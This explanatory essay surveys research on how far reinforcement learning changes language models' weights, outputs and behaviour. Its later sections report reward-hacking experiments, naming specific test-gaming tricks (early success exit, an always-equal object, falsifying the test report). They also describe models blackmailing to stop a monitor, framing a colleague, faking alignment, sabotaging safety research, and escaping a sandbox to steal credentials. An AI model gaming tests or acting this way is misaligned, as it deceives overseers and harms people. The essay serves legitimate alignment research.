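If the base model, training data and recipe stay the same, a longer run usually performs better on the kind of task it trains on. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the 100,000-hour run, and it closely predicted the rest. Within such a run, ranking checkpoints by total compute roughly ranks them by performance, but the differences in compute aren't proportional to the differences in performance.

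This order holds only while training remains stable and the model doesn't overfit. Khatri and colleagues' original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because the model too often reached its length limit before finishing an answer. When Cheng, Xie and colleagues trained on only 500 problems, performance on new problems eventually fell. The later model had received more RL and might have moved further from the base model, but it was worse at the task.

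The order is also less reliable outside the trained subject. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that their fitted curves predicted maths scores well but were less accurate for coding and planning. They also trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same maths problems, with the same number of updates and rollouts. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Their FLOP totals would differ somewhat because the models differ in size and answer length, but that difference could hardly explain opposite effects.

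A small change in the data can also reverse an effect. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen once on 48,000 maths problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems, for 200 updates each. They counted how many problems from CodeContests, a set of programming tasks, each model could solve within a large number of attempts. One of the trained models solved more problems than the base model, and the other solved fewer.

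One run can expand what a model can do on one benchmark and narrow it on another, and a single compute figure can't represent both changes. After the maths-only run, Qwen solved 51% of the problems in a planning task called BoxNet within 1,024 attempts, up from 34%. On AIME 2024, it solved more problems on the first attempt than before but fewer within 1,024 attempts.

Developers' public comparisons rarely keep everything but compute the same. xAI reported new algorithms and infrastructure for Grok 4 along with more RL, so the effect of the extra compute can't be separated from the effect of the new recipe. Cursor's comparison is better controlled. Cursor says it scaled RL 20 times further for Composer 1.5 than for the earlier model, and both started from the same pretrained model. If Cursor also kept its recipe and data much the same, this is good evidence that RL improved the newer model's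 coding more, but not that it improved it 20 times as much.

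## How far does RL move a model's weights and outputs?

Researchers have measured how far RL moves a model's weights and outputs. In the open models they tested, RL generally moved both less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did for a similar gain on the trained task, probably because RL trains a model on its own samples. Generating these samples, called rollouts, takes up most of a run's GPU-time. Since the rollouts probably help keep the change small, a large amount of rollout compute does not by itself indicate a large change.

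### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after RL and counted the weights that differed. RL changed 4% to 32% of the weights across ten models and seven algorithms, whereas SFT changed 85% to 94%.

Only three of the seven algorithms sample rollouts during training. The other four, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), learn from better and worse answers collected beforehand. In the four models trained with rollouts, RL changed 14% to 32% of the weights. The share was lowest in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had by far the longest run of the four.

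The changed weights were spread across nearly all the layers. Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models did at least as well as the originals, so the gains apparently did not require changes to the other weights. One new model scored 72.2% on a maths benchmark, compared with 69.8% for the original.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found larger changes with a stricter test. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which can hide real changes in weights smaller than about 0.001. Zhu and colleagues instead checked whether the stored numbers were identical. By this test, RL had changed 8% to 64% of the weights and SFT 81% to 99%. These are some of their results, converted from the share of weights that stayed the same:

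| Starting model | Training | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT on mixed data, giving R1-Distill 1.5B | 97% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | RL on maths (DeepScaleR) | 46% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | RL on code (DeepCoder) | 55% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | RL on mixed data, over 3,000 steps (ProRL) | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on maths | 81% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL on maths | 32% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL on maths | 8% |

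### How rounding hides small changes

Many of the weights that look unchanged did move during training, but too little to change their stored values after rounding. RL runs commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of one millionth, that takes about 60 steps in the same direction. A thousand steps in random directions would typically move the weight by only about 0.00003, which is too little to change the stored value.

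The trainer usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes add up, but runs the model with the rounded values. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main factor in how many of the rounded values change. A higher rate pushes more weights past the rounding threshold.

Two experiments support this explanation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their RL training entirely in 32-bit numbers. The new models performed identically, but no longer had a large share of unchanged weights. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate and found that most of the previously unchanged weights now changed. The share of changed weights therefore depends heavily on the number format and the learning rate, neither of which appears in a compute total.

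Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because different runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five RL runs that started from one model and used different data. In one block of the network, both runs in a pair had changed 55% to 60% of the weights that either had changed, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They conclude that the structure a model acquires in pretraining steers RL's changes toward certain weights.

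Some of this overlap probably comes from rounding too. A smaller change is enough to alter the stored value of a small weight, and all five runs started with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that RL's visible changes fell on small weights more often than chance would predict. When they scrambled some of a model's layers without changing what the model computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. But the scrambling included rotations, which also alter which weights are small, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

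Their other evidence depends less on rounding than a count of changed weights does, and is better evidence that RL moves weights less than SFT. A weight matrix can be broken down into directions, each with a strength, and the strongest directions affect its output most. RL left these directions and their strengths nearly unchanged, while SFT rotated the directions much further. This was also true of two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one by SFT and one by RL, that had reached similar maths scores.

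### How small an adapter can match full RL?

Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of RL's changes to the weights, which is the number of independent directions the changes cover. Although RL changed a minority of the weights, the rank averaged over 99% of the maximum in the four models they checked.

Experiments with LoRA seem to support the opposite conclusion. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix. At rank 1, the lowest possible, these are a single column and a single row. An adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, and can change the matrix in only one direction.

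*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared RL on all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with RL on adapters of various ranks, using two sets of maths problems and trying several learning rates for each method. Even rank-1 adapters, which have about 3 million parameters (0.04% of the model's), reached the same accuracy as full RL. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base and harder problems gave almost identical learning curves at every rank. In supervised training, however, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity.

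Thinking Machines had expected this result, because a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per rollout. Its run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the adapter's parameter count. The sampled tokens also affect the update, but they come from the model itself, so they add no outside information about the task. By the same argument, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines predicts, but did not test, that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's result.

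Other work found similar results in small models. *Tina* (2025) reports that RL with LoRA made a 1.5-billion-parameter model competitive with other RL models built on the same base. In short runs with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA without a KL penalty preserved accuracy, and that higher-rank adapters moved the model's outputs further from the base model's.

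Nearly full-rank weight changes are compatible with the success of rank-1 adapters, because rank counts every direction in which a matrix moved, however slightly. Random noise in the updates is enough to give a change full rank, even if the accuracy gain depends on a few directions. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank changes with every training method they tried, including SFT.

The adapter results also show that the number of changed weights is a poor measure of influence. A rank-1 adapter adds a column multiplied by a row, which gives a matrix with almost no zeros, so before rounding it changes nearly every weight in the matrices it is added to. Full RL may visibly change only a fifth of the weights. Yet the two models can be equally accurate, even though the adapter changes more weights and full RL's update has a far higher rank.

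### How far the outputs move

Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much RL and SFT make a model forget. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, coding and instruction following. As RL improved the model on the new task, its scores on the other benchmarks barely fell. When SFT improved the model on the new task, those scores fell substantially, most sharply when the new task was maths. A robotics model showed the same pattern.

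They then looked for a measurement that would predict the losses. The best was a KL divergence between the base model and the trained model on the new task:

$$\sum_x p_0(x)\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p(x)}$$

This is the KL divergence defined earlier, but with the base model's probabilities $p_0$ and the trained model's $p$ swapped. It is large when the trained model has nearly stopped producing outputs that the base model often produced.

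Because RL on language models takes a lot of compute, they did most of this search with a small image network. They trained it to recognise digits and clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether the second round of training used RL or SFT. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

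RL's advantage came from reaching high accuracy with a small KL divergence. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly in a short style 20% of the time, correctly in a long style 5% of the time, and incorrectly the other 75%. RL samples four short correct answers for every long one and reinforces both. If training kept that ratio and continued until every answer was correct, the model would use the short style 80% of the time and the long style 20%. SFT on correct answers written only in the long style would make the model use that style every time. Both models would always be right, but the RL model would be 1.4 nats from the base model and the SFT model 3.0, using the KL divergence defined earlier.

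Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this. With pass-or-fail rewards and some simplifying assumptions, RL converges to the policy closest to the starting one among those that always succeed, a tendency they call "RL's Razor". The proof uses the KL divergence described earlier, while the forgetting result uses the reversed one, so the theory doesn't fully explain the experiments. In the image task, however, the earlier version predicted forgetting almost as well, at 93%. The proof also assumes a simpler set of possible policies than a neural network's.

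SFT can cause less forgetting than RL if its examples are close enough to what the model already does. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would give the smallest KL divergence. A model trained with SFT on those labels forgot less than one trained with RL.

### Sampling keeps the change small

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic puzzles with RL raised its accuracy on the puzzles by 60 percentage points and left its average on other tasks almost unchanged. SFT on answers from a larger model raised puzzle accuracy by 26 points and lowered the average on other tasks by 36.

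They tested which part of RL kept forgetting low. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Replacing GRPO with an older algorithm that doesn't compare rewards within a group gave smaller gains on the new task but usually about as little forgetting. They attribute the low forgetting mainly to on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model as it trains.

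Other experiments support this. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but took them from another model, behaved like SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in the weights. SFT on a model's own correct answers changed only 9% of its weights, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own changed over 90%. In their test, removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping hardly affected the share of changed weights.

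RL can sample more answers than another training method and still change the model less. Chen, Razin and colleagues compared RL with a form of SFT that samples five answers per problem from the starting model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them for two passes. RL sampled five new answers per problem on each of two passes, so it sampled twice as many. In the two small models for which they report KL divergence, the divergence from the starting model was 7 to 26 times as large after SFT as after RL. A measure of influence based on the number of sampled answers would rank these runs in the wrong order.

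Fresh samples matter more for limiting forgetting than the amount of sampling. When Chen, Razin and colleagues sampled new answers only at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and still reached high accuracy. A developer might therefore keep a model close to its base while sampling less often than RL normally does.

KL divergence on the new task is also a less reliable guide to forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest. Across Chen, Razin and colleagues' runs, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52, so it explained about 27% of the variation. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on general-knowledge questions, SFT on its own answers produced a smaller KL divergence but more forgetting than SFT on another model's answers.

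On-policy sampling doesn't guarantee a small change either. By the earlier KL measure, a model that always solves a problem must be at least $-\log p$ from a base model that solves it with probability $p$, which is 6.9 nats if the base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Zhu and colleagues show that a single on-policy step can move the outputs only a little, but thousands of steps can add up. In a simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, RL also caused forgetting when the new task was far from what the model already did.

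### Can the trained model solve new problems?

A model can move a short distance and still gain or lose abilities. Researchers often test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, pass@k is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on a single attempt at a problem from 1% to 90%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once and the trained model almost always does, so most of the difference disappears. If the base model's success rate had been zero, more attempts would not have narrowed the gap.

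Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that base models catch up when $k$ is large enough. They argued that RL mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, which researchers call sharpening. Sharpening fits RL's Razor, because reinforcing correct answers the model already produces lets RL reach high accuracy without moving the model far.

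Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion after a much longer run on varied tasks. It reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. Zhu and colleagues found that this run also changed more weights than the shorter runs from the same starting model.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that RL's effect depends on the training that comes before it. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They trained these copies on grade-school maths with RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL. RL alone raised both pass@1 and pass@32. On the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 from about 2% to 18%, although some repeat runs on early copies brought no improvement. When SFT came first, as is usual, it raised pass@32,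 and the RL that followed lowered pass@32 slightly while still raising pass@1.

They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL mainly refined them. A model trained with RL alone had to find its own solutions. RL alone also left scores on six benchmarks unrelated to maths essentially unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 percentage points on average.

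This experiment doesn't refute Yue, Chen and colleagues, because the base model might catch up if given more than 32 attempts. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@32 of only 28%. RL could raise that to nearly 100% without enabling the model to solve any problem it couldn't solve before. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. Bansal and colleagues rewarded correct formatting during RL, while the base model couldn't reliably follow instructions and needed eight worked examples in its prompt.

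Earlier SFT cannot explain all the disagreement either. ProRL started from a model that had already gone through SFT, yet it reported new abilities. Cheng, Huang and colleagues applied RL directly to Qwen3-14B-Base and found that the model then solved fewer AIME problems within 1,024 attempts than it had before RL. Bansal and colleagues' explanation might still apply to that result in a broader form. Thinking Machines notes that Qwen3's pretraining data already improves its maths, so the base model may have seen many worked solutions before RL began.

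The effect of RL also depends on the difficulty of the task and the pretraining data. On competition problems, RL alone did worse than SFT until Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to pretraining. A model four times as large scored higher but gained no more from RL. Increasing the number of rollouts per problem did not change the final result of RL.

Whether RL adds abilities therefore seems to depend on the base model, the tasks and the earlier training, so "sharpening" does not describe all RL. Even where RL only sharpens existing abilities, the change can matter a great deal in practice.

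### Does the distance grow with compute?

None of these studies plots the change in weights or outputs against rollout compute, but several track it over update steps. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of changed weights in one run rose quickly, then levelled off at around 20%. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) followed RL runs with models of 1 and 4 billion parameters and found that the share kept rising gradually while accuracy went up and down.

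If each step in a run uses the same number of rollouts, a plot of distance against steps is also a plot of distance against the number of rollouts. But it can't show whether the extra sampling or the extra updates moved the model. Separating the two would require runs with the same number of updates and different amounts of sampling, with the distance measured at the end of each. Bansal and colleagues varied the number of rollouts, but they compared maths results, not distances.

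Across runs, the number of training steps has no consistent relationship with the share of weights changed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for over 20 times as many steps as the run that levelled off at around 20%, but RL changed only 14% of its weights. It is a much larger model, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that within a model family, larger models tend to have a smaller share of changed weights. Among Zhu and colleagues' runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, ProRL and its successor changed 62% and 64% of the weights, compared with 46% to 55% for three other runs. This suggests that longer training changes more weights, but ProRL also used more varied data.

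Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with far less RL than frontier systems. Most of the models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and many of the runs trained on a single subject. R1-Zero, the largest RL run in these comparisons, probably used less than 1% as many operations for RL as for pretraining, whereas xAI described Grok 4's RL as "pretraining scale". Mukherjee and colleagues concede that all the models they studied might be undertrained and that much longer RL could change more weights, though they think this unlikely. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the link between KL divergence and forgetting holds at frontier scale.

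## Can a little RL compute change behaviour a great deal?

A small amount of RL compute can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so low RL compute is not evidence that RL had little influence. OpenAI's InstructGPT models showed this in 2022, and in a 2026 experiment, 24 updates changed how a model behaved far outside its training task. But similar experiments on other models found weaker effects, and runs of equal length had very different effects depending on what RL rewarded and how the prompt described it.

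### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model, into a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors also ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model to predict their rankings. OpenAI then used PPO to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

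The paper gives compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and its RL stage took 60, about 1.6% of the pretraining compute.

Most of that 1.6% probably went to training on pretraining text rather than to RL. The run drew 256,000 rollouts, but it also trained on eight times as many passages of GPT-3's pretraining text, to stop the model's benchmark scores from falling. If each passage filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, the 6N rule gives about 50 petaflop/s-days for this text. Even if every rollout and its prompt also came to 2,000 tokens, sampling, training and the reference model's forward pass would take only about 10 petaflop/s-days. The two parts add up to the published 60, so RL probably used at most 0.3% as much compute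 as pretraining.

The pretraining text restored some of the lost benchmark scores, but the contractors liked the answers about as much without it. Most of the RL stage's compute went to this text, yet the rest apparently had more effect on the contractors' preferences.

The effect was large enough that the contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% with the examples in GPT-3's prompt.

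RL accounts for only part of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3. The InstructGPT models also had supervised fine-tuning, and models with only that training already did better than GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. GPT-3 was also easy to beat because it was only a base model. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 generated three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT generated the story.

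OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. It argues that the training could teach few new ones because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. Even if that is right about abilities, the way the model used them changed a great deal, so a compute ratio is a poor guide to changes in behaviour.

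The change in behaviour was also uneven, as training made the model much more obedient but not less harmful in general. Although over 96% of the training data was in English, the largest model could follow instructions in other languages, but it sometimes answered in English. When a prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request they were about as toxic as GPT-3, and when a prompt asked for toxic text they produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues found no improvement on tests of bias.

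### Broad changes from narrow training

OpenAI's training made InstructGPT follow instructions, as intended. Narrow training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers in unrelated conversations, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. This was supervised training, so it isn't direct evidence about RL compute.

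In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a similar effect from RL in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al.). They used coding tasks from Anthropic's own training in which a model could pass the tests by cheating, which is known as reward hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) lists three ways to cheat in these tasks. The model could end the program with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or change the test report to "passed".

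The models learned about these tricks from hints in the prompt or from machine-written documents, such as articles and blog posts, that the researchers added to earlier training. MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models six tests of misalignment unrelated to the coding tasks. According to Jose and Stastny, models that had learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors, pretended to share their developers' aims and sabotaged safety research.

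The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable. The models still learned to cheat but did not become more broadly misaligned.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with only 24 updates, each on four problems. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct solutions would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. Even with 64 rollouts of 10,000 tokens for each problem, which is probably a large overestimate, the run would have taken about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 0.01% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

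The misalignment measure was the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model probed for misconduct, and the other two came from a monitor test and a colleague test. In the monitor test, the model learned that a company was about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and it had information it could use as blackmail to prevent the installation. In the colleague test, the model worked for a trading firm that would expand its AI programme if one more human manager broke the rules, and the model could fabricate a violation.

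By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so in nearly every rollout. Their misalignment scores rose along with their cheating, to between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores didn't rise this way in models that never learned to cheat, including those trained on a version of the tasks without the loopholes. Models given an inoculation prompt, such as one stating that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case", cheated but had about the same misalignment scores as models that didn't cheat.

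All of these runs had the same planned number of updates. Whether RL made the model broadly misaligned depended on whether the model could cheat and whether the prompt approved of cheating, and a compute total would not reflect either factor.

The learning rate may help explain how 24 updates did so much. At 0.0001, it was a hundred times the rate in Yu and colleagues' run. With an optimiser such as AdamW, 24 updates at that rate can move a trained number by up to about 0.0024, compared with 0.001 for a thousand updates at the lower rate. (The comparison is less direct if the run trained a LoRA adapter.)

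Supervised training that probably used more compute failed to prevent the effect. Before RL, Jose and Stastny trained some models on about 56,000 synthetic documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. If they trained on all of these roughly 400 million tokens with LoRA, this took around 10²⁰ FLOP, about three times the generous estimate for the RL run.

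After this training, the models described reward hacking favourably and kept doing so when challenged. But once RL had taught them to cheat, their misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and misconduct. In a separate test, however, documents that connected cheating with particular ethical stances led the cheating models to adopt those stances. Earlier training can therefore influence the effect of RL, but it seems better at adding new associations than at overriding old ones.

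### Replications with weaker effects

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the Anthropic experiment with two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. All four learned to cheat under most settings when the prompt described the tricks, but none became consistently misaligned across the tests. Only the Olmo models learned to cheat when synthetic documents described the tricks instead.

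Their published overall rates of misalignment equal the sum of four test results divided by six, as if two further tests had scored zero. They had dropped two of Anthropic's six tests, so the table averages the remaining four instead, which raises each rate by half:

| Model | Source of the tricks | Average of four tests | Monitor test | Colleague test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 6.0% | 1% | 18% |
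| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 6.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 9.6% | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 19.3% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 15.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 9.4% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 8.6% | 15% | 15% |

These are among the most misaligned runs, and most of the misalignment came from the monitor and colleague tests. The two Olmo 7B runs with documents differed only in their random seed, yet one model framed a colleague 65% of the time and the other 39%. Chance can therefore change behaviour a great deal when compute is nearly the same.

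Inoculation prompting gave no clear benefit here. In one set of runs, models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest misalignment rates on the monitor and colleague tests. Jose and Stastny did find a benefit, but they used a different model and different tests. Golechha and colleagues also used a stricter judge, which counted only clear ill intent, self-interested scheming or deliberate harm, so the levels of misalignment in the two experiments aren't comparable.

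The open models may be less prone to this effect, whatever the training method. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done with other models, its published overall rate rose by only about 4 percentage points. Golechha and colleagues also suggest that a model with only three tricks to learn can memorise each one without becoming more inclined to cheat in general.

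Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, provide some evidence that memorisation is not the whole explanation. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding tasks that allowed cheating. In both models, the cheating generalised to new tasks with a different structure, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Neither model became egregiously misaligned.

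A comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post quotes a similar finding from OpenAI. Researchers there found no case of a model that sometimes took misaligned actions adopting a misaligned persona like those seen in emergent misalignment. A model can therefore learn to cheat widely without becoming hostile, and researchers don't yet know what determines whether it becomes hostile.

### Why a few updates could be enough

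Millidge, whose post on the information in RL was discussed earlier, points out that RL often brings strong gains within ten steps, and can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of steps. This seems odd if RL provides so little information. His explanation, which he calls obviously speculative, is that most of the information in pretraining is about predicting words that have no bearing on the task, so it is noise to someone who cares only about the task. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, but that bit is about whether the model succeeded at the task.

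He compares RL to lowering the learning rate late in pretraining, which reduces noise and lets the model quickly pick up details it had been missing. Pretraining spreads this gain over everything the model predicts, while RL concentrates it on a few tasks. This may be why RL makes models much better at some things and hardly better at others.

By a rough count, the shortage of bits need not prevent a large change in behaviour. DeepSeek used 512 rollouts per update for R1-Zero, so ten such updates would give 5,120 results. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, each result carries about 0.47 bits on average, and together they carry about 2,400. By Byrnes's measure, raising the success rate on a task from 0.1% to 90% takes only about 10 bits.

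At a success rate of 0.1%, however, failure is so predictable that each result provides only about 0.01 bits. The same 5,120 rollouts would include around five successes and provide about 58 bits in total. This fits Millidge's view that RL needs a strong base model. He doesn't think RL could teach a model language from scratch, and he argues that developers now add training on task-like text before RL so that the model succeeds often enough to learn.

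One part of his case is weaker. He notes that RL does better than repeated fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers, although fine-tuning has a loss on every token, and concludes that irrelevant tokens drown out the useful signal in fine-tuning. But if the reward $r$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the samples are fresh, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid q)\right]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]$$

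Up to scale, the left side is the average update from fine-tuning only on successes, and the right side is the direction that raises the success rate fastest. Simple RL follows the same direction on average, so irrelevant tokens cancel out in both methods. RL's advantage would have to come from something else, such as fresher samples or the comparison with the group's average reward, which reduces noise. That still fits an explanation based on signal and noise, but it doesn't support a contrast between the two objectives.

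Millidge also notes that in a large model, a small change to the parameters can change behaviour a great deal. This would explain how RL can transform performance on a task while leaving the weights and outputs close to the base model's by the measures described earlier.

A similar argument may apply to goals. A commenter under Byrnes's post argued that they may take little information to specify. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* (2026), an opinion piece without data, describes how this could work. A model trained on text by rude Larry, polite Bob and honest Alice learns to predict all three, and later training may only change which of them it imitates. If a model had learned a thousand such characters, picking one would take about ten bits, regardless of how much text it had needed to learn them.

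The idea that RL chooses among human characters could explain emergent misalignment. Golechha and colleagues think that a model trained to do bad things may generalise to being a bad model. An inoculation prompt would block this generalisation by giving the cheating an innocent explanation, as it did in Jose and Stastny's runs. But the idea may apply only to light RL. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that heavy RL can make a model's written reasoning less readable and less faithful, which is hard to explain as a choice among human characters.

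Byrnes can be right that pretraining also contributes to a model's goals even if selecting those goals takes few bits, because the model must already have the concepts that define them. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, RL rewarded the model for passing coding tests, not for blackmail or for framing a colleague. The model had learned about such schemes in earlier training, and RL made it more likely to use them.

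Drawing on human text doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. The same commenter noted that pretraining data includes the notebooks of sociopaths and stories about deliberately strange aliens. He thought RL might produce a ruthless system with a few leftover human habits, or an eager, humanlike one with ruthless instincts it would reject on reflection. He saw no way to tell which from RL's percentage of the training.

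### Does more RL have a larger effect?

These cases show that a low compute total can go with a large change in behaviour, but not that a higher total means a larger change. They are also not a typical sample, since researchers chose to study cheating expecting it to have wide effects. Jose and Stastny's runs without loopholes were just as long and had no such effect.

A much larger RL run also changed behaviour less broadly in one respect. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models, with large-scale RL on 80 production environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. The checkpoint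 it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack.

Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no way to score highly by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research. Jose and Stastny's model, after 24 updates, misbehaved in the monitor and colleague tests, which offered no score. The models, tasks and tests all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the larger run had less influence overall. Qi and colleagues also warn that ordinary behavioural tests hardly reveal Hacker-Opus's misalignment, so the tests may have missed some problems.

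Even within one run, behaviour doesn't always change steadily. In several long runs, Golechha and colleagues saw a model learn to cheat, fall back to almost no reward, and then learn to cheat again more reliably. A checkpoint saved while reward was low has had more RL than one saved just before the fall, but cheats less.

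## Does discounting rollouts show that humanlike values survive RL?

Leaving rollouts out of the count does not show that humanlike values survive RL. It lowers the ratio of RL to pretraining FLOP by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.7, but that ratio is a poor measure of changes in behaviour anyway. There are better reasons to expect human priors to persist, and they have little to do with how much compute sampling uses.

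The argument from discounted rollouts runs as follows:

1. In some recent models, RL took nearly as much compute as pretraining.
2. Most of the RL compute went to sampling rollouts.
3. Sampling changes no weights, so it taught the model nothing.
4. RL therefore changed the model far less than the ratio suggests.
5. The model's human priors, including humanlike values, therefore largely remain.

RL may have used nearly as much compute as pretraining in a few models. The best-known claim of this is xAI's about Grok 4, but if xAI meant equal GPU-time, RL took perhaps 20% to 40% as many operations as pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, RL probably took less than 1% as many operations as pretraining. Byrnes first wrote that he vaguely recalled RLVR taking more than half of all training compute. When a reader asked for the source, he couldn't remember it and changed the figure to the reader's 20%,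 which was an AI system's guess.

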